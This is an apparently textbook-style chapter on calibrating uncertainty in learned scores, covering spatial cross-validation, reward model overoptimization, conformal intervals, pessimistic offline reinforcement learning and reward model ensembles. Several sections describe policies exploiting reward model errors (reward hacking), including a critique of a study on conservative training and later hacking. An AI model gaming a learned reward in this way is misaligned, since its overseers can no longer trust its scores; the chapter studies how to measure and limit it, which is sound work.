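Some agents avoid the Bellman equation's long chain of estimates by learning a model of the environment and using it to simulate what will happen. They can then estimate their uncertainty at each step from the disagreement among several predictions of the next state. *Biased Dreams* (2026) examined models that make these predictions in a compressed representation, as many recent agents do. During long simulated sequences, the disagreement at each step stopped reflecting how far the sequence had drifted from the real environment, and the models overestimated the reward. Adding up the disagreement across steps would not have corrected this, because it was too small where the errors had become large.

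## Testing the error bar on cases that are far away

An error bar is the right width if actual errors are, on average, as large as it implies. To check this, a developer needs cases with known true values, and usually gets them by setting aside a random tenth of the data before training. These cases mostly test the error bar close to the training data. For example, if a geologist sets aside a random tenth of the boreholes in an orebody, most of them will be near boreholes used for training. Errors there show how well the model fills gaps between samples, but not whether its error bars are right a kilometre outside the data.

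### Random folds, blocks and matched distances

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured how much random splits can overstate a map's accuracy. They had estimates of forest biomass for about 60,000 one-kilometre squares in central Africa, based on 11.8 million trees, and trained a random forest to predict biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain. In cross-validation with ten random folds, the model explained 53% of the variation. When they left out whole clusters of squares instead, it explained 14%. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, close to the 82 tonnes for a model that always predicts the mean.

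They also measured how accuracy changed with distance by removing all the training squares within a given radius of each of 1,000 test squares. The model explained 50% of the variation when no squares were removed, about 15% at a radius of 50 kilometres and almost nothing beyond 100 kilometres. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the first model at every radius. The first model had mostly used the satellite and climate data to identify where a square was, and had predicted values like those of nearby squares.

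Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that leaving out blocks can be too harsh a test. If samples cover the whole map, few places are far from one, so a test that removes every sample within 350 kilometres measures errors that the map's users will rarely meet. The researchers treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could compute the real error everywhere, and repeatedly drew 500 samples from it. The spatial methods overestimated the error whether the samples were spread out or clustered. Random folds gave nearly the right error when the samples were spread out but underestimated it when they were clustered.

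They argue that the sound method is to pick new test places at random from the whole area that the map covers, with a known chance of picking each one. For a reward model, this would mean collecting trusted labels for a random sample of the current policy's responses. That gives an unbiased estimate of the reward model's average error on this policy's responses, but not on those of the policy that further training will produce.

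Without such a sample, an analyst can choose folds that reproduce the distances the model will meet in use. Mila, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, introduced this idea, and Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, made it fast enough for large datasets. Suppose a mine has boreholes at 0, 1, 5, 6, 10, 11, 15 and 16 kilometres along a road, and wants predictions at 20 and 21. The nearest borehole is 4 kilometres from the first place and 5 from the second. The analyst tries several ways of grouping the boreholes into folds and measures how far each held-out borehole is from the nearest one still in the training set:

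| Boreholes held out together | One | A neighbouring pair | Half the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training borehole (km) | 1 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 10 |
| Mismatch $W$ (km) | 3.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The mismatch $W$ is the area between the cumulative curves for the distances in the test and the distances in use. Holding out pairs gives the smallest $W$, so the analyst uses those folds. In simulations on a map of the Iberian Peninsula, matched folds gave reasonably reliable error estimates whether the samples were regular, random or clustered, and the estimates were worse when $W$ was larger.

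The match in the example is still imperfect because half of the held-out boreholes have training boreholes on both sides, which makes them easier to predict than places beyond the end of the road. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) repeated the Amazon study with matched folds and found a related problem. The estimates were reliable except when all the samples came from outside the area to be mapped. In that case they were too optimistic, because parts of the new area had conditions unlike any in the samples. Counting only places inside the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the truth.

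### An error-by-distance table for a learned score

The same test works for a reward model or a value function. The developer holds out whole groups of cases, such as every coding task, every response from one language model, or every response from the later stages of a policy's training. The developer then fits the model and its error bar to the remaining cases.

The next step is to get trusted values for the held-out cases. For a value function, the developer can run the policy being evaluated from each state many times and average the returns. For a reward model, the trusted values might come from experts or an answer key. Because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, the test should compare differences, such as each response's score minus that of a reference answer to the same prompt, and the error bar must also be for that difference.

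The developer then measures how far each case is from the remaining training data, sorts the cases into bins by distance, and divides the mean squared error in each bin by the mean predicted variance. With invented numbers:

| Distance from the training data | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mean predicted variance | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Mean squared error | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.96 |
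| Ratio | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The error bars are accurate for nearby cases. In the far bin, the predicted standard deviation is 0.7 and the typical error is 1.4, so the error bars are half as wide as they should be. If the errors were normally distributed, an interval meant to contain 95% of the true values would contain about 67%. This problem could easily go unnoticed in a random held-out set. If 95% of the cases were near, 4% in the middle and 1% far, the overall ratio of typical error to predicted standard deviation would be 1.11.

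Errors in the trusted values also add to the squared error. If each value is the average of four experts' judgements, each with a standard deviation of 1, it has a variance of 0.25. The near bin would then have a squared error of 0.50 and a ratio of 2, even though its error bars are right, so the developer has to subtract 0.25 before computing the ratio. With 200 independent, normally distributed errors, the ratio has a standard error of about 10% of its value, and with 20 it is about 32%. Responses from one held-out policy tend to share errors, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 independent ones, and it would be better to hold out several policies in turn.

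A ratio of 4 could mean that the far errors are widely scattered, or that the scores are too high on average. For example, scores that are 1.2 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.72 around that average, also give a mean squared error of about 1.96. The developer should record the mean error in each bin as well. Doubling the far error bars makes them wide enough on average in both cases, but if the scores are too high on average, the intervals will still be centred too high.

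Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that lowering a score in proportion to its variance is useful only if the variance tracks the real uncertainty. In the far bin above, this penalty would be a quarter of the intended size.

### Letting a model play the human

Responses from a held-out language model may be unfamiliar to the reward model, but they were not optimised to score highly on it. To test the error bar on responses a policy produces in training, a developer needs trusted values at many stages of that training, which would take a great deal of human labelling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers.

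The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a small model using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. They recorded both the small model's score and the gold score. The difference between the two is the small model's error, so the experiment measures error as a function of how far the policy has moved.

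They measured that movement by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With natural logarithms, KL divergence is in units called nats. Setting the gold score of the starting policy to zero, they fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, and is back at zero when $d$ is 5. The formula for best-of-$n$ came from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

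The winner's curse alone can't explain the fall. If the true scores were normally distributed and the learned scores added independent normal noise, the expected true score would be the weighted average that Krige used for ore grades, which would rise more slowly than the learned score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses moving outside the reward model's training distribution. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

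Using a gold model in place of people has two weaknesses. The small models had the same architecture as the gold model and may share some of its errors, which would make the measured gap too small. The gold score also can't be used to detect where labels differ from what people want.

Later experiments supported the general shape and also examined the effect of the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

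Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and $p$ is the share of all responses that would be candidate answers to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the logarithm comes from the bound on the highest of many normal draws, which also limits the optimizer's curse. If $p$ is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit only from $4.2\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. The derivation assumes that the scores of different responses are independent, which is like kriging with a range of zero, so comparisons provide no information about responses that weren't compared.

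The predicted pattern fitted well even though real reward models do generalise. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain.

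None of these experiments measured distance from the reward model's training data. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. Suppose the starting policy writes 1% of its answers as poems and 1% as tables. Changing it to write only poems or only tables gives the same KL divergence, $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. But if the annotators compared thousands of tables and no poems, the reward model's scores would be far more reliable for tables. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the comparisons came from the policy's own responses, so the two distances were probably similar. They may differ when a developer reuses a reward model trained on other models' responses.

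KL divergence isn't a good way to compare optimisation methods either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-$n$ for a similar effect, and a policy can also change in ways that affect neither score. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is only about 5.2 nats for $n=512$, and no response becomes more than 512 times as likely as before. Reaching the 25 nats at which the gold score returned to zero in the example above would take about 200 billion samples. A reward model that performs well under best-of-512 has therefore passed a test fairly close to the starting policy, and reinforcement learning may go much further.

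### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into intervals that contain the true value a chosen share of the time. It doesn't require normally distributed errors or even a good model. In its simplest form, a developer takes 99 calibration cases from outside the training set, computes the absolute error on each, and finds the 90th smallest. If that error is 1.9, every new prediction gets an interval of plus or minus 1.9. When a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

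This argument holds only if the 100 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Even then, the 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the 90% of cases near the training data and 3 for the 10% far from it. The interval is then about plus or minus 1.93, and it contains the true value for 95% of the near cases but only 48% of the far ones.

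Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to fix this with UARM, a method whose intervals vary in width. Their reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts a series of quantiles, the levels below which given shares of the ratings should fall. Calibration then determines how many gaps between neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to contain 90% of the true ratings. The intervals are wide where the predicted quantiles are spread out. With enough calibration data, coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual response, but only if the predicted quantiles approach the true ones and each distribution of ratings has a single peak.

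The researchers tested UARM on three datasets. They kept the half of the test cases with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variation in ratings the model explained:

| Dataset | Random half | Best earlier method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 36% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 77% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 96% | 99% |

These figures show that the widths help pick out reliable scores, but not how often the intervals contained the true rating or how well the method works while a policy is training. Pan and colleagues say that their calibration set comes from the training distribution, and that a severe shift during policy training may make the intervals less reliable. The quantiles describe how much ratings vary for similar responses, which includes noise that more data wouldn't remove. For an unfamiliar response, the network has to extrapolate the width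 too, so the width won't necessarily grow with distance from the training data.

Reweighting can repair some of the damage from a shift. Suppose that training changes the policy in the earlier example until half its responses are far from the training data. The old interval of plus or minus 1.93 now contains the true value only 71% of the time. The developer can weight each calibration case by the density ratio

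$$w=\frac{\text{share of such cases in use}}{\text{share of such cases in the calibration set}},$$

which is $0.5/0.1=5$ for far cases and $0.5/0.9=0.56$ for near ones. The weighted calibration errors give an interval of about plus or minus 3.85, which restores the average to 90%. It now contains the true value for nearly all the near cases and 80% of the far ones. Calibrating on the far cases alone would give them 90%, with an interval of about plus or minus 4.9. Either way, the result depends heavily on a few cases. With these weights, 100 calibration cases are worth about 36 equally weighted ones.

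Ratios like these are hard to estimate when each case has many features. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, use the same idea to estimate a map's average error, but choose weights that match only a few summaries, such as the share of cases in each distance class. In their simulations, this removed most or nearly all of the bias of ordinary cross-validation when the validation cases covered the conditions of use. On a real map of air pollution in Germany, ordinary cross-validation overestimated the error, so an unrepresentative test can also be too pessimistic.

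Reweighting also assumes that the reward model makes the same errors on a given kind of response in use as in calibration. A policy in training may break this assumption by finding responses of a familiar kind that the model overrates. If it does, the developer needs new labels for responses from the current policy.

Weighting can't correct for a kind of case that is missing from the calibration set, because the denominator of the ratio is zero and there are no errors to weight. With exact ratios, the weighted method would return an infinitely wide interval, which is correct but useless. With estimated ratios, it may return an ordinary-looking interval instead. For example, if the last distance class is "more than 5" and all its calibration cases lie between 5 and 6, a response at a distance of 500 gets the same weight as those cases and an interval based on their errors.

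## Choosing actions when no new data can be gathered

Decisions often have to rely on data already collected. A plant's owner may forbid a new controller to experiment, and a chatbot has to answer the user without first asking annotators which of its drafts is best. One approach is to consider only options similar to those in the data. Another is to lower the estimated values of dissimilar options during training. Pessimism, in the narrower sense, subtracts a penalty from each estimate that grows with the estimate's uncertainty.

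### Keeping to actions in the log

Extrapolation error enters Q-learning through the maximum in the training target, which includes actions that nobody has tried. Fujimoto and colleagues removed those actions from the maximum:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, (s',a')\,\in\,\text{log}} Q(s',a').$$

In the earlier example, a state led back to itself and the network valued the untried action B 0.1 higher than A. The restricted maximum covers only A, so the error never starts to grow.

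If a problem has finitely many states, each action has only one possible result, and the log shows what happened after every state it reaches, this rule provably finds the best policy that uses only logged actions. Starting from any logged state, the learned policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. It can be better, because it can join the start of one recorded run to the end of another. The guarantee doesn't hold if an action can have several results, because a single record then doesn't establish what the action does.

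Motor commands are continuous, so a robot's log almost never contains the same state and action twice. For such problems, Fujimoto and colleagues built BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning). One network generates several actions that resemble the logged ones, a second adjusts each slightly, and BCQ takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a single candidate and no adjustment, BCQ only imitates the log, but it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the size of the adjustments grow. On simulated robots, BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every log. It did much better than the policy behind one log, an expert that had acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise the rest of the time. When the log came from an expert without these disturbances, plain imitation did best.

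BCQ still evaluates proposed actions that may not be in the log. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this completely. Their method, IQL, learns a value $V(s)$ that lies between the average and the maximum of the logged actions' values, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

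The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the result is the average. With a higher $\tau$, falling short of a good action's value costs more than exceeding a bad one's, so $V(s)$ rises towards the maximum. The result is called an expectile. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one is worth 4:

| Share of records with the good action | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=0.7$ | $\tau=0.9$ | $\tau=0.99$ |
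|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 9.5 |

A high $\tau$ is needed to give a rare good action its full value, but it also gives more weight to any logged action whose value the network overestimates.

IQL then trains $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$ with ordinary squared error, which averages over lucky and unlucky results. For a gamble that pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, averaging gives the correct value of 5, whereas the expectile at $\tau=0.9$ would give 9. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the logged actions, weighting each by $e^{k(Q-V)}$. If $k$ is 1, an action rated 2 above $V$ gets a weight of 7.4, and one rated 2 below gets 0.14.

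Kostrikov and colleagues found that simpler methods, which estimate values only for the policy that collected the data, did well on basic locomotion but very poorly in mazes where the agent had to combine parts of several runs. IQL did much better in those mazes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that an agent can improve on the behaviour in its log without maximising over unsupported actions. But the finished policy can still choose such an action. In the earlier example of the car and the tree, a policy network that can represent only one peak may steer straight ahead.

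### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CQL, which lets the agent consider any action but lowers the values of those missing from the log. It adds a penalty to the usual Bellman loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The first term of the penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL) pushes down the values of actions the current policy favours, and the second pushes up the values of logged actions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the Bellman loss holds the values of logged actions in place, so the penalty falls mostly on other actions. If the policy changes slowly and the penalty is strong enough, the estimates are no higher than the true values on average over the policy's actions, although CQL can still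 overrate an individual action.

According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the amount by which CQL lowers a state's value depends on

$$\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid s)},$$

if there is no approximation error. Here $\pi_{\text{log}}$ is the policy that collected the data. Suppose it took action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. The sum is 0.11 for a policy that always takes A and 9 for one that always takes B. It would be the same whether the log contained ten records of B or a million, whereas a kriging variance would shrink as the records accumulated. With a fixed $\alpha$, CQL therefore penalises an action for being unusual, even if its value is well known.

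The same paper tested CQL on logs that mixed expert and random behaviour from two simulated robots. Performance fell as the share of random data rose, possibly because the formula penalises the expert's actions more as they become a smaller part of the log.

A narrower correction addresses the tendency of networks to continue upward trends in value beyond the logged actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* trains the value function to give the lowest possible value to actions that no agent could take, such as motor commands 100 to 1,000 times the allowed limit. If the lowest reward is −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, that value is −100. This bends the trend downwards with little effect on values inside the allowed range. The complete method matched or beat earlier ones on a range of standard tasks, but the penalty explains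 only part of that result, because the method also scales the rewards, uses an ensemble of value functions and keeps the policy close to the logged actions.

### What a penalty has to bound

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, worked out how large an uncertainty penalty must be. Suppose an agent must choose once among 101 actions whose rewards have noise with a standard deviation of 1. One action has a true value of 1 and 100 records. The other 100 actions have a true value of 0 and one record each. The highest of those 100 single rewards is about 2.5 on average, so an agent that picks the action with the highest average reward will almost certainly pick a worthless one, which is another case of the winner's curse.

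Subtracting a penalty of $3.5/\sqrt{n}$ from the average of each action with $n$ records gives the good action a score of about $1-0.35=0.65$ and the best of the others about $2.5-3.5=-1$. The multiplier of 3.5 is large enough that all 101 averages lie within their penalties of the true values with a probability of about 95%.

Write $\Gamma(a)$ for the penalty, $\hat a$ for the action with the highest penalised score and $a^*$ for the best action. If every estimate $\hat\mu(a)$ is within $\Gamma(a)$ of the true value $\mu(a)$, then

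$$\mu(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat\mu(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat\mu(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\;\ge\;\mu(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

The first step requires a valid error bar at the chosen action. Nobody knows in advance which action that will be, so the error bars must hold for all actions at once. The second step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest penalised score, and the third uses the error bar at the best action. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action, which is 0.7 here, however poorly the log covers the worthless actions.

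For decisions over $H$ steps, Jin and colleagues analyse pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and chooses the action with the highest result. If the penalties bound the errors of these estimates for every state, action and step at once, the loss compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

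$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1^*,a_1^*)+\Gamma_2(s_2^*,a_2^*)+\dots+\Gamma_H(s_H^*,a_H^*)\big],$$

where $s_h^*$ and $a_h^*$ are the state and action at step $h$ when the agent follows the *best* policy. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a version for discounted rewards, in which the penalty at step $t$ has a factor of $\gamma^t$. If the penalty is 0.1 everywhere and the discount factor is 0.99, the loss could be as large as 20. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 100, so even modest penalties can add up to a weak guarantee.

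When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the penalty is a multiple of the uncertainty from the Bayesian linear head described in the section on error bars. In the more general kernel version, it is a multiple of the kriging standard deviation. The multiplier in the linear proof is proportional to the number of features times the number of steps. With 4,096 features and 100 steps, that product is about 400,000, even though no value can exceed 100. Splitting the data between steps replaces the number of features with its square root, but the product is still 6,400. A developer would normally choose a far smaller multiplier by experiment, and the proof wouldn't cover it.

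The guarantee is also uninformative when the log has few records of what the best policy would do. If the example is reversed, so that the good action has one record and the 100 worthless actions have 100 each, the good action scores about −2.5 and the best of the others about −0.1. The pessimistic agent therefore takes a worthless action. The bound on its loss is 7, which is correct but useless when the actual loss is 1. An agent that chose the highest average would have found the good action about 77% of the time. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that pessimism avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value might be high.

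Jin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is some problem where its expected loss is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the best policy's path. This is a worst-case result, and as the example shows, an incautious agent can still do better in a particular problem.

Their theorem also assumes that the rewards and next states in the log come from the environment in which the agent will act, and depend only on the logged state and action. If a plant has replaced a pump, its log from before the change fails this condition. A log also fails if the operators reacted to an unrecorded warning sound whose cause also affected the results.

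Developers usually can't prove that a penalty bounds a neural network's error everywhere, so they use approximations. In their work on a pessimistic auxiliary policy, Zhang and colleagues train two value functions and subtract half the gap between their estimates from the mean, which gives the lower of the two. When computing training targets, they move the policy's action a short way in the direction that raises this lower estimate, and they report that this improved two existing offline methods. But both networks can easily give the same wrong estimate.

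### Combining the scores of several reward models

A developer with an ensemble of reward models must combine several scores for each answer into one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The paper notes that the mean isn't cautious, because a policy can exploit an answer that only one member overrates. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as one member doesn't overrate the answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used the lowest score, partly for its simplicity, in an ensemble whose members share one language model.

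Hahami and colleagues showed in 2026 that one formula contains all three rules. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that an answer's true score is $r$. In a ensemble of ten, each member's score gets a probability of 0.1. Now imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $q$ but has to pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the adversary can achieve:

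$$\tilde r=\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

To solve this, define $q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing $p$ in terms of $q^*$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\beta\log Z+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary's best choice is therefore $q^*$, and

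$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the distribution, and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with a fixed multiplier.

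Developers already use a KL coefficient during training to penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. Hahami and colleagues use the same number for $\beta$, although they note that the two could differ. Using the same number makes some sense, because a smaller coefficient lets the policy move further from familiar responses and also makes the reward more pessimistic.

Suppose eight of ten members score an answer 3 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

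| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's weight on the two low scores | 27% | 93% | 100% |
| Exact pessimistic reward | 2.06 | 0.54 | −0.84 |
| Gaussian shortcut, $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$ | 2.06 | 0.78 | −12.0 |

The shortcut works well when $\beta$ is 10. When $\beta$ is 1 it isn't cautious enough, and when $\beta$ is 0.1 it gives a score far below any member's. An answer that all ten members scored −5 would then rank above one that eight of them scored 3.

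Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when $\beta$ is small. The variance is also unreliable in a small ensemble, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members. A developer who uses the shortcut could keep the result from falling below the lowest member's score. None of these rules helps when the members share an error, since an answer that all ten members wrongly score 3 gets a 3 under every rule.

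### Caution in best-of-N sampling

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block apply pessimism to best-of-$N$ sampling. They penalize each candidate using a form of random network distillation, in which a predictor learns to match a hidden layer of the reward model instead of a random network, and its error is the penalty. The predictor is trained on answers to questions from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The same language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, generated both these answers and the candidates. Training the predictor requires no human labels.

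The researchers rescaled the scores and the penalties to have the same mean and spread, combined them, and generated up to 512 answers per question. They also tried the same penalty, without retraining, on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). In the table, the first figure in each cell is the accuracy at the best number of answers, and the second is the accuracy at 512:

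| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination nearly eliminated the harm from generating more answers. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone did best. Used alone, the penalty ignores the learned score and returns the most familiar answer, so the reward model must have been favouring wrong answers there. The researchers' explanation is that it had learned to reward superficial signs of quality. A developer without an answer key wouldn't have known to ignore the reward model on those benchmarks.

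Familiarity helps only if the language model's typical answers are better than the ones the reward model picks. In the paper's main example, the reward model favoured a long wrong answer that didn't use the required format, while the penalty favoured a short correct one that did. Part of the gain may therefore have come from following the format, which matters less for advice or essays.

The researchers also varied the weight on the penalty and compared their target with a random network. A weight of 0 means the reward model alone, and a weight of 1 means the penalty alone. These are the accuracies on GSM8K with 512 answers:

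| Weight on the penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target from the reward model | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Random network as target | 71.2% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 72.9% |

The random-network penalty helped a little at 512 answers, but generating fewer answers would have helped more. The reward model alone reached 78.9% at its best number of answers, while adding the penalty gave at most 78.7%, whatever its weight or the number of answers. With the reward model's own features, the best result was 82.1%.

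This penalty isn't in units of reward and has no known relation to the size of the reward model's error, so the theorem by Jin and colleagues doesn't apply. Yu, Wu and Block prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-$N$ in a simplified linear setting, under conditions they describe as somewhat strong.

### When the penalty is wrong

A penalty for unfamiliarity lowers the scores of good and bad unfamiliar answers alike. Suppose an unusual but correct proof and an unusual false one both score 3 with an uncertainty of 2, while a routine partial solution scores 2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves both proofs at 1 and the partial solution at 1.8, so the system chooses the partial solution. It avoids the false proof but also rejects the correct one, which is the best answer, and only new evidence could tell the two proofs apart.

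Penalizing uncertainty can make the choice worse when the uncertainty estimate is poor. Suppose an honest answer scores 3.2 with an uncertainty of 0.5. A misleading answer scores 3.0, but all the ensemble members make the same error in scoring it, so its uncertainty is only 0.1. The system would return the honest answer based on the original scores, but subtracting the uncertainties changes the scores to 2.7 and 2.9, so it returns the misleading one.

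A developer also has to choose the strength of the penalty, which usually requires some cases with known true values. Yu, Wu and Block could compare penalty weights because they had the correct answers. When nobody can collect such cases, the developer has to base the strength on a similar problem or on a judgement about which kind of mistake would be worse.

### Conservative training and later reward hacking

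Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy trained to stay near familiar behaviour is a less safe starting point for further training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference comparisons without a separate reward model. They used values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for DPO's coefficient $\beta$, which controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. They then trained each policy further on GSM8K questions, using the mean score of three small reward models, and tracked its accuracy.

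To measure reward hacking, the learned reward and the accuracy are each divided by the size of their initial value. The measure is the total amount by which the scaled reward exceeds the scaled accuracy over training, ignoring points where it is lower. The most conservative policy had the worst total, 145.8, compared with 31.1 and 43.0 for the other two.

Three policies are too few to establish a trend. If $\beta$ had no effect, the totals would still come out in this order one time in six, so the paper's claim of statistical significance is mistaken. The gap was also negative for most of training. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means that the learned reward was lower than the accuracy, with each measured relative to its starting value, but the paper describes it as overestimation. For the least conservative policy, the gap fell as low as −3 million, probably because the initial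 accuracy was zero, leaving only a tiny constant to divide by. If so, the totals for the three policies aren't on a common scale.

The proposed explanation is also weak. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training lowers the policy's entropy (the variety of its outputs), which pushes its responses away from the reward models' training data. But the entropies were nearly identical, at 0.81 to 0.82, and they conclude from their own derivation that entropy should rise with $\beta$ or stay the same. The most conservative policy's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, with a cosine distance of about 0.163 against 0.175. Disagreement among the reward models was higher on those responses, though, at 2.09 against 1.80.

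The penalty for moving away from the starting point in the second stage was also proportional to $\beta$, so the policies differed in both stages and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first. This makes the study weak evidence that conservative training causes later reward hacking. It also doesn't test what would happen if the second stage were pessimistic too, because that stage used the mean of the reward models' scores and didn't penalize their disagreement.

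## Exploring and collecting data in new regions

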